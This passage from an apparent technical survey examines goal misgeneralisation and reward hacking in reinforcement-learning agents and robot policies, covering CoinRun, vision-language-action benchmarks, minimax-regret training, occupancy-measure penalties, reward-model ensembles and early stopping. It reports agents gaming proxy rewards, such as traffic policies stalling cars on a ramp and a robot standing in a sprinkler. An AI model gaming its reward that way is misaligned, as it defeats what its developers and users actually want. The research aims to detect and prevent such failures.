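Tests on old behaviour may miss the errors that a policy learns to exploit. *Rollback* (2026) replayed the actions from eight failed real episodes five times each in a world model, and the judge reported no false successes in the 40 videos. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between imagined and real success rates across six combinations of task and policy, but they measured it before reinforcement learning gave the policies a chance to exploit the world model.

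A fuller test would use actions from policies at several stages of imagined training. Researchers would replay each sequence in a physics simulator, have the judge score the true video, and ask people what the imagined video shows. For rollouts that the judge called successful in imagination but that actually failed, the results would separate the causes as follows:

| What people see in the imagined video | Judge's verdict on the true video | Source of the false success |
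|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | World model |
| Failure | Success | Judge |
| Failure | Failure | Judge, when it scores generated images |
| Success | Success | Both |

In the last row, correcting only the world model or only the judge would not remove the false reward. The researchers would also need to let each policy act freely in the physics simulator, because a policy may respond to a failed grasp by trying again, while a replay continues with the recorded actions.

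## When the reward is right and the robot still learns the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, every reward in training is correct, unlike in the cases so far, where the reward model or the simulator was wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, mentioned earlier, in which an agent in the video game CoinRun ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

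### The coin at the end of the level

The agent starts at the left of each level. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The 100,000 training levels all differed, so the agent couldn't memorise one route and had to learn to avoid enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

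As in the red cup example, pursuing the real goal or its substitute had earned the same rewards throughout training. The researchers expect an agent to learn the substitute when it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback.

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic, the part of the learning algorithm that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The policy and the critic had trained together on the same correct reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

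Agents in other games also learned substitute goals. One that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and it earned reward for opening chests with them. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random levels helped further. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

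### Telling a changed goal from a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little true reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if it were optimising a different reward. This excludes agents that fail only because their skills do not carry over to the new environment.

To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of a rollout τ. The first is that an agent was pursuing some reward R, and the second is that a device was following some fixed rule d with no goal. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over all the candidates:

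p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its true reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over its rollouts.

They tested this on scripted routes through a 20-by-20 grid. Each square was a candidate goal, and a device could react only to the kind of square in front of it. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

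| Route | −ln p_agent | −ln p_device | Probability that the route is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| To the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The route in the third row is about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The test therefore distinguishes going to the wrong place from wandering. But it needs a list of possible goals and a prior over them, and Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they relied on watching what the agent did.

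### A robot that takes the wrong object skilfully

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, looked for similar failures in two vision-language-action models, π₀.₅ and GR00T-N1.7, that had learned the simulated LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. They separated changes that leave the required movement the same from changes that require a different one. The table averages the models' success rates over four groups of ten tasks.

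| Test condition | Movement required | π₀.₅ | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Familiar | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Familiar | 96% | 92% |
| Objects with a new appearance | Familiar | 87% | 77% |
| Objects in swapped positions | New | 27% | 1% |
| New target or goal | New | 26% | 20% |

A developer who averaged the middle three rows would see moderate robustness and miss the pattern. The last row is low even though the new tasks were feasible. In one of the four groups, a scripted program given the objects' positions completed 90 of 100 new tasks, while π₀.₅ succeeded in 11%.

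Success rates don't show what the robot did when it failed, so Chen and colleagues ran 381 further rollouts of π₀.₅. They changed the verb, object or destination in the instruction, or kept the instruction and moved things in the scene. An annotator compared each rollout with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the training data. In 69% of rollouts, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task. In 27% it carried out the changed requirement or came close, and in 4% it did nothing coherent.

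| Change | Rollouts | Familiar behaviour | Followed the change | Nothing coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New destination in the instruction | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Several parts of the instruction | 30 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Target swapped with another object | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Target moved by 10 cm | 30 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Swap and 10 cm shift together | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded location of the object | 60 | 8 | 47 | 5 |
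| All 381 rollouts, including other changes | 381 | 264 | 101 | 16 |

The 69% depends on the mix of changes. With two of them, the 10 cm shift and the reworded location, the familiar behaviour can still be correct. Without those two, the share rises to 87% of 291 rollouts.

The labels also depend on human judgement. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts, and the two annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether a behaviour was familiar. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, was 0.78. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. The annotators agreed less often (73.5%) when choosing among all seven detailed labels, so the broad division is more reliable than the finer ones.

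In the nine rollouts that combined a swap with a shift, the researchers kept the instruction the same but placed another object 10 cm from where the target used to stand. The robot reached for that object every time and picked it up smoothly. It corrected for the shift, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. It used the camera to guide its hand but not to find the object that the instruction named.

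Language still influenced the robot's choice of behaviour. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the robot switched to another task from its training data in 21 of 30 rollouts. A policy that ignored language would mostly have stayed with the original task. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly replaced the internal representation of the scene and instruction with one computed for a different task. The arm then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of 200 without the replacement.

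### When the scene gives the task away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe another shortcut, in which the policy infers the task from the scene without needing the instruction. They trained a vision-language-action model without any instructions and compared it with the same model trained normally.

| Benchmark | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
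| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO Goal share one scene, so a policy without instructions can only guess which task to perform, and 9.8% is about what guessing would achieve. In the other rows, the scene nearly always identifies the task.

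Lian and colleagues express this with an inequality from information theory. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how closely actions depend on the instruction once the scene is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is at that point. If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, that uncertainty is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If each scene appears with only one instruction, the uncertainty is zero, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that the instruction matters.

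These experiments show that a policy can do well without instructions, but not that a normally trained policy ignores them. The normal model scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, which shows that it used the instructions there. The two shortcuts differ because the policies in the table's second column had no language to use, while Chen and colleagues' π₀.₅ policy responded to language and still chose a familiar task.

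Benchmarks from 2026 measure more directly whether policies use their instructions. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) replaced the instructions for 28 simulated tasks with paraphrases, blank text, instructions for other tasks or random English words. The success rate of ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, barely changed under any of them, and the researchers suspect that it ignores its language input. The two-armed version of π₀.₅ succeeded 64% less often with paraphrases and 91% less often with random words. Yet ACT succeeded more often on the two-armed tasks with the original instructions (44.5% compared with 12.6%), so a high success rate is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

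A fall in success is also hard to interpret. A policy that obeyed the instruction for another task would fail the original task too, and a policy confused by a paraphrase may have lost its skill rather than chosen another goal. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, therefore record what the robot completed. Each of their scenes contains several objects and destinations that would make a plausible task. If S is the share of rollouts that complete the instructed task and D the share that complete another one, the language following rate is

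L = S / (S + D)

This is the probability that the robot did the right task, given that it completed one. The table compares familiar tasks with tasks that involve kinds of object not in the training set.

| Policy | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new kinds of object | L, familiar tasks | L, new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, one arm | 62.8% | 26.4% | 87.6% | 44.1% |
| π₀.₅, two arms | 68.7% | 18.6% | 92.9% | 28.7% |
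| GR00T-N1.6, two arms | 47.0% | 26.1% | 87.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms | 41.2% | 52.4% | 73.2% | 79.5% |

π₀.₅ seldom completed the wrong task with familiar objects, but with new ones it did so more often than it completed the right one. In the one-armed tests, these rates imply that the robot competently completed the wrong task in roughly a third of all rollouts, compared with about 9% on familiar tasks. The measure excludes rollouts in which the robot completed nothing, so it can't show how many of those began with the wrong object.

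GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model, controlled the arms through tool calls without training on these tasks. It was clumsier on familiar tasks but did not get worse with new objects. Its apparent improvement with new objects may come from the mixture of tasks, since it was much better at picking and placing than at passing objects between the arms. The comparison still suggests that the instructions do not by themselves explain the failure of π₀.₅. GR00T-N1.6 also did comparatively well. Its vision-language model was frozen during training, and Wilcox and colleagues think this may have preserved its knowledge of unfamiliar objects.

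### Wrong goal or failed generalisation?

The CoinRun agent learned from a reward, but these robots mostly learned by copying demonstrations. Chen and colleagues call the familiar behaviours "retrieval-like" to say that they match a demonstrated task, not to explain what produces them. So whether the robots have a wrong goal is a matter of interpretation.

People who say the robot learned a wrong goal can point to how competent its failures are. Only 4% of the π₀.₅ rollouts were incoherent, and the robot adjusted its movements to reach the wrong object after that object had moved. If we treat task success as the true reward, this resembles the third row of the grid-world table, where the agent goes to the old place after the goal has moved. The rule "take whatever stands in the usual place" also predicts the robot's behaviour better than the rule "take the named object".

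In an experiment closer to CoinRun, Chen and colleagues took a π₀.₅ policy that had learned from demonstrations and gave it 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, with a reward for actual success on the original tasks. Its success rate during training rose from about 80% to 88%. With swapped objects or new targets, its success rate stayed within 4 points of its previous level in all four groups of tasks. The correct reward improved the policy on the training tasks but did not correct its choice of target. However, the policy had already learned this fault from imitation, so the experiment shows only that reinforcement learning preserved it, and the result comes from one training run.

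The opposing view is that a policy trained by imitation need not represent any outcome. It may have learned the movements that usually go with an instruction, plus small visual corrections like those in the demonstrations. Such a policy would also follow an object that moved by 10 cm. In five rollouts, the robot combined pieces of different tasks, which is hard to describe as pursuing one goal. When the instruction names an unfamiliar object, the robot may not have learned what the word refers to, which is a missing skill even if the grasp that follows is skilful.

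Replacing the internal representations turned the arm towards the other object, but the robot never completed the other task, so this doesn't settle the question either. The representation might contain a direction of movement and not a goal. The failure might also be a side effect of the method, because the replacement came from the first image of the other task and gave the policy no current view of the scene.

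A better test would make the familiar movement useless but leave the wrong outcome possible, for example by blocking the usual path to the wrong object or moving that object by half a metre. If the robot found another way to reach it, it would be behaving like the CoinRun agent, which could reach the end of levels it had never seen. Failed generalisation would fit if the robot could no longer reach the object. The 381 rollouts included no such obstacles, and their shifts were small.

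On present evidence, the robots competently act on the wrong target, but nobody has shown that they learned a goal in the stronger sense. The term goal misgeneralisation also strictly requires training on a correct reward, which the imitation-trained policies did not have. In both cases, the practical problem is that more data of the same kind can't separate the right behaviour from the wrong one, as with the feeding robot's reward model. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by training on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original demonstrations. In every case, success with swapped objects or new targets stayed at least 34 points below success on the training tasks.

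### Looking for the levels where the policy does worst

In CoinRun, a few levels with a displaced coin were enough to expose the wrong goal, but someone had to know that the coin's position mattered. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way to find such levels automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for that level:

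regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed set of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the policy's largest regret on any level. In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, repeatedly chooses levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those.

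Suppose there are only two environments. In A the coin is at the right-hand end, and in B it is on a ledge, where an agent running right will miss it. Training is 99% A and 1% B, but the agent will later meet 10% A and 90% B. The best possible reward is 1 in both. One policy always runs right, and another goes to the coin but is slightly clumsy.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average in training | Largest regret | Average in deployment |
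|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Go to the coin | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Running right earns a higher average reward than going to the coin, because failing completely in B lowers the average less than being slightly clumsy everywhere. Going to the coin is better under minimax regret, because an adversary would always choose B against a policy that runs right, and that policy earns nothing in B until it learns to fetch the coin.

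Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two general results. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the substitute goal falls more than C short of the best true reward. In the other levels, every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Suppose also that training finds a policy within ε of the best possible score on its objective.

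- **Average reward.** If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, one policy that training could find pursues the substitute goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true reward.
- **Minimax regret.** Every policy that training could find comes within ε of the best true reward in deployment, whatever α and β are.

The first result shows only that ordinary training can fail. In the example, α is 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average might end with the policy that runs right.

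The second result follows from the theorem's assumption that the policy can identify which level it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε over any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

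The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose any level that could occur in deployment and the reward is correct in all of them. The proof also assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret, although the bound worsens only gradually if the adversary is weaker. If the policy can't fully observe its level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound has to allow for it.

Regret also works better here than worst-case reward. If a wall makes the coin unreachable in a third environment, both policies earn nothing there, so worst-case reward doesn't distinguish between them. Their regret in that environment is zero because no policy could do better, so an adversary that looks for high regret would not choose it.

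### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first and on a dish in the second. The third had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and the keys maze until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish maze, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

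The regret-based methods usually succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of them learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The simpler adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them. ACCEL, a more advanced adversary, also made small random edits to those levels, which produced more high-regret levels. When ACCEL had the exact maximum reward for each level, agents learned the right goal in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

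That exact value came from a program that solved each maze, and a robot developer would rarely have such a program. The alternative is to estimate the best possible reward as the highest reward earned on the level so far. Suppose the mouse could earn 3 by opening three chests, but has only ever opened one because it spends its time collecting keys. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, while the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary skips the level that would correct the mouse. With such estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze.

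The adversaries also depended on having distinguishing levels. When training included none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create one.

No robot has yet been trained this way in these experiments. A robot arm would add a difficulty, because the method needs a correct reward in rare scenes, for which a learned reward model has the least training data. If the reward model scores opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one, as Robometer did, the adversary's regret estimate will be low in a scene that exposes the mistake.

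### Demonstrations that separate the goals

Chen and colleagues add the missing distinctions to the demonstrations that robots learn to imitate. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, pairs demonstrations that have the same instruction but different scenes, each requiring a different movement. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded path to match, replayed it, and kept it if the task succeeded. Both demonstrations in a pair are used in the same training update.

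The images must show which movement is needed. When the researchers mirrored one group of scenes front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right avoided this.

In a comparison with matched training, average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%, and success with new targets rose from 21% to 28%. The new demonstrations produced most of the improvement with swapped objects, and the pairing added 2 to 5 points in three of the four task groups. An annotator who relabelled the 381 rollouts found that the new policy followed the changed requirement in 47.5% of them, up from 26.5%. Part of that increase may come from a different fine-tuning recipe.

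The researchers also trained a real UR5e arm to put objects in a box, using 400 demonstrations for each main model. They trained one model on a single table layout and the others on four layouts, with the 400 demonstrations split evenly among the four.

| Training | Original layout | Unseen positions | Two cans swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 20 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 12 of 14 |
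| Four layouts, in pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 20 of 20 |

The four-layout models in the last column had trained without the layout that matched the swap. The improvement is large and needed no extra demonstrations. It may reflect better reaching as well as better choice of target, because a robot that has practised in only one layout can lack the skill to reach other positions. The swap result is better evidence about the choice of target, since the arm had already learned to reach both positions.

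Lian and colleagues change the training objective instead, so that developers can reuse existing demonstrations. Their method estimates which actions are likely from the scene alone, p(a | v), and which are likely given the instruction as well, π(a | v, ℓ). It then rewards a large value of

ln [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = ln p(ℓ | a, v) − ln p(ℓ | v)

The right side is high when the action reveals something about the instruction that the scene does not. If a scene contains a carrot and a spoon, reaching for the carrot makes the instruction "put the carrot on the plate" much easier to guess.

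In the SimplerEnv simulator, the method raised average success over four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real Franka arm, a model trained on four vegetables in the same scene picked up and placed the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 without the method. When the task used a block whose colour was not in the training data, successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30. The published figures count only successes, so they don't show how many of the remaining failures involved the wrong object.

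Training on a greater variety of tasks has not reliably helped on its own. Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 further tasks to the training set while keeping the amount of computation fixed. Success with new kinds of object fell slightly for both pretrained models, from 26.4% to 23.0% for π₀.₅ and from 11.6% to 8.7% for the older π₀. The only clear gain was for π₀ when objects appeared on the other side of the table. The extra tasks used familiar verbs with other objects, in scenes that already offered several plausible tasks, so they may have added few distinctions missing from the original data.

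Training on the paired demonstrations had an equally selective effect. When the instruction named a new destination, π₀.₅ completed the original placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, down from 29 before that training. When the instruction named a new object instead, it still picked up the black bowl. Every instruction in that group of training tasks had named the same bowl, so the policy could complete them without using the object's name.

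## Limiting how far the policy may move from familiar behaviour

New training data can separate only the goals that a developer thought to separate. Another approach is to assume that the proxy reward will stay imperfect and limit how strongly training optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a house-cleaning robot to show why unlimited optimisation is so demanding.

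The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Omitting the kitchen is harmless if the robot either cleans each room or leaves it dirty, because a set of clean rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner. But if the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those two rooms twice as much.

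Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Ignoring small differences can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each room scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5. If the kitchen is worth only 2, the same proxy is unhackable.

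Even the harmless proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day averages 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are possible, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is the same for every policy. Considering only policies with high proxy scores doesn't remove the problem.

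A learned reward model is unlikely to meet this condition. But the definition covers every possible pair of policies, including many that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest studying whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation.

### A guarantee near the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much optimisation an imperfect proxy can support. They require only that the proxy correlates positively with the true reward, with correlation r, over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. They define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

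This definition misses some of the failures described earlier. The drawer robot's success rate rose, so if the true reward counts only successes, the robot did not hack its reward by this definition, no matter how often it opened the wrong drawer.

The guarantee uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the sum of these shares multiplied by the rewards. Let q(x) be the reference policy's share for a state and action x, and p(x) the trained policy's share. The chi-squared divergence between them is

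χ² = Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / q(x)

To put the rewards on the same scale, subtract each one's average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation. Call the results P for the proxy and T for the true reward. Under the reference policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of P × T is r. The difference D = P − rT has mean 0 and variance

1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r²

Training changes the average of D by

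Σ (p − q)D = Σ [√q × D] × [(p − q)/√q]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the other. Here the first sum of squares is the variance of D, which is 1 − r², and the second is χ². The average of D can therefore rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). This rise also equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

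Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If training raises the proxy by 1 with a χ² of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If training raises the proxy by 1.5 with a χ² of 9, the lower bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8 = −0.375, so the true reward may have risen or fallen. A developer who compared only the proxy scores would choose the second policy.

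Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter limit by finding the worst true reward compatible with the correlation:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

This gives 0.8 in the first example and −0.36 in the second. Both formulas guarantee an improvement exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the newer one raises the guaranteed amount without letting the policy move further.

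Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes common. Raising a behaviour's probability from 50% to 90% gives a χ² of 0.64, and raising it from 1% to 90% gives 80, which is 125 times as much. The KL divergence is only ten times as large in the second case. If the reference policy never produces the behaviour, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. This fits the feeding robot, whose reward model failed in states that its training rollouts almost never reached.

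### Why limiting the actions may not be enough

Language-model developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of a model's outputs. The equivalent penalty for a robot would compare the old and new policies' action probabilities in each state, but small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

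The same can happen to a robot that slides a cup along a table. Suppose the reference policy moves the cup 1 cm left or right with equal probability at each step, and training raises the probability of moving right to 60%. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. But after 100 steps, the cup is at least 20 cm to the right in 54% of rollouts, compared with 3% before. If a glass stands there, the robot now hits it more than half the time, where before it rarely did.

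A penalty on occupancy measures would directly reflect the cup's new positions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that treats each response as a single action, which may explain why the simpler penalty, on action probabilities, has been useful for chatbots.

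Occupancy measures are harder to calculate, because they depend on everything that follows from each action. In Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q with a classifier that learns to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, as Tien and colleagues did to measure distribution shift. ORPO subtracts more reward where the classifier indicates that the trained policy has moved further from the reference policy.

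ORPO's classifier keeps learning as the policy changes, unlike the frozen classifier that policies exploited in Tien and colleagues' work, but it can still fall behind the policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation trained the classifier too little, and policies still reached states and took actions that the reference policy never produced. They did so much less often when the classifier was trained more thoroughly.

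### Results in five simulated environments

Three of the test environments for ORPO come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). In the traffic environment, a policy controls some of the cars on a motorway and its entry ramp. The true reward depends mainly on commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the motorway could drive faster, but passengers on the ramp were stuck.

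Pan and colleagues tested nine hand-written proxies, and five led to a fall in true reward. In four of these, behaviour changed abruptly as the policy network grew, so tests of smaller policies gave little warning. By contrast, policy size mattered little in the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues. A robot developer shouldn't assume that a reward that worked with a small policy will remain safe with a larger one.

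Laidlaw and colleagues used five environments. Three were this traffic task, a pandemic simulator in which the proxy leaves out political costs, and the glucose simulator, in which the proxy rewards cheap treatment. The fourth was a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

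The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and both penalties use chi-squared divergence.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
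| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not trained |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below its reference policy. With the penalty on states and actions, policies improved on the reference in all four environments where the two penalties differ. In the traffic and glucose tasks, they achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought, but in the pandemic task only 11%.

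These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. Liu and colleagues instead chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case reward. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.44√χ² at a correlation of 0.9, or 0.95√χ² at 0.3. Since the proxy gain can never exceed √χ², the guarantee for a weak proxy allows almost no movement that doesn't raise the proxy score.

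Liu and colleagues used the same five environments, so neither study tested a robot arm. Classification would be harder with camera images. Two batches of images may differ in lighting or background even when the robot behaves identically, and a classifier that detects this difference will penalise the policy for a change the policy did not cause.

### Giving disputed behaviour a low score

A developer can also discourage unfamiliar behaviour by training several reward models and comparing their scores, without measuring the behaviour's distance from the reference policy. If the models were trained on different samples or started from different random parameters, their scores should be similar for familiar behaviour and may differ for unfamiliar behaviour. A pessimistic rule gives a low reward to behaviour whose scores differ.

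*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two such rules for language models. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. An invented example with three reward models shows how they would treat the 2017 grasping robot:

| Behaviour | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
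| Real grasp | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Hovering, one model detects the trick | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Hovering, no model detects it | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

If one of the three reward models gives the trick a low score, both pessimistic rules rank the real grasp first, but the simple average does not. Neither rule helps if all three models make the same mistake, as they probably would in the 2017 experiment, because all would have been trained on the same mistaken labels.

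Adding more reward models doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose each model's error has an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3. One model's total error is then √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Averaging 16 models reduces it to √(0.4²/16 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, but averaging more can't reduce it below 0.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training converges on the best policy for the biased reward.

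*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports this pattern in language models. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an ensemble likewise improved the language model's true reward only slightly.

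Even reward models for robots built by different teams can share an error. Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so taking the lower of the two scores would probably still have rewarded it. Averaging helped in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where the false scores were specific to individual reward models.

Pessimism can also suppress good behaviour that is new. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that subtracting a penalty for disagreement among reward models eliminated over-optimisation in a summarisation task, while averaging their scores alone did not. The researchers warn that this penalty may discourage unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad. A robot that discovers a better grip could lose reward only because the models have never scored that grip.

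### Stopping before the true reward falls

The simplest limit is to stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain when to stop. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and optimisation moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, both increase at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

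In a two-dimensional example, let x be the share of rollouts in which a robot puts a cup on the shelf, and y the speed of its arm. The proxy reward is 2x + y, but the true reward is 2x − y because the owner also cares about wear. Starting from x = y = 0, the proxy rises most steeply when x increases twice as fast as y.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
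| Every rollout succeeds | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Arm moves faster | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Arm moves faster still | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Once every rollout succeeds, x can't rise any further, and only speed can increase the proxy.

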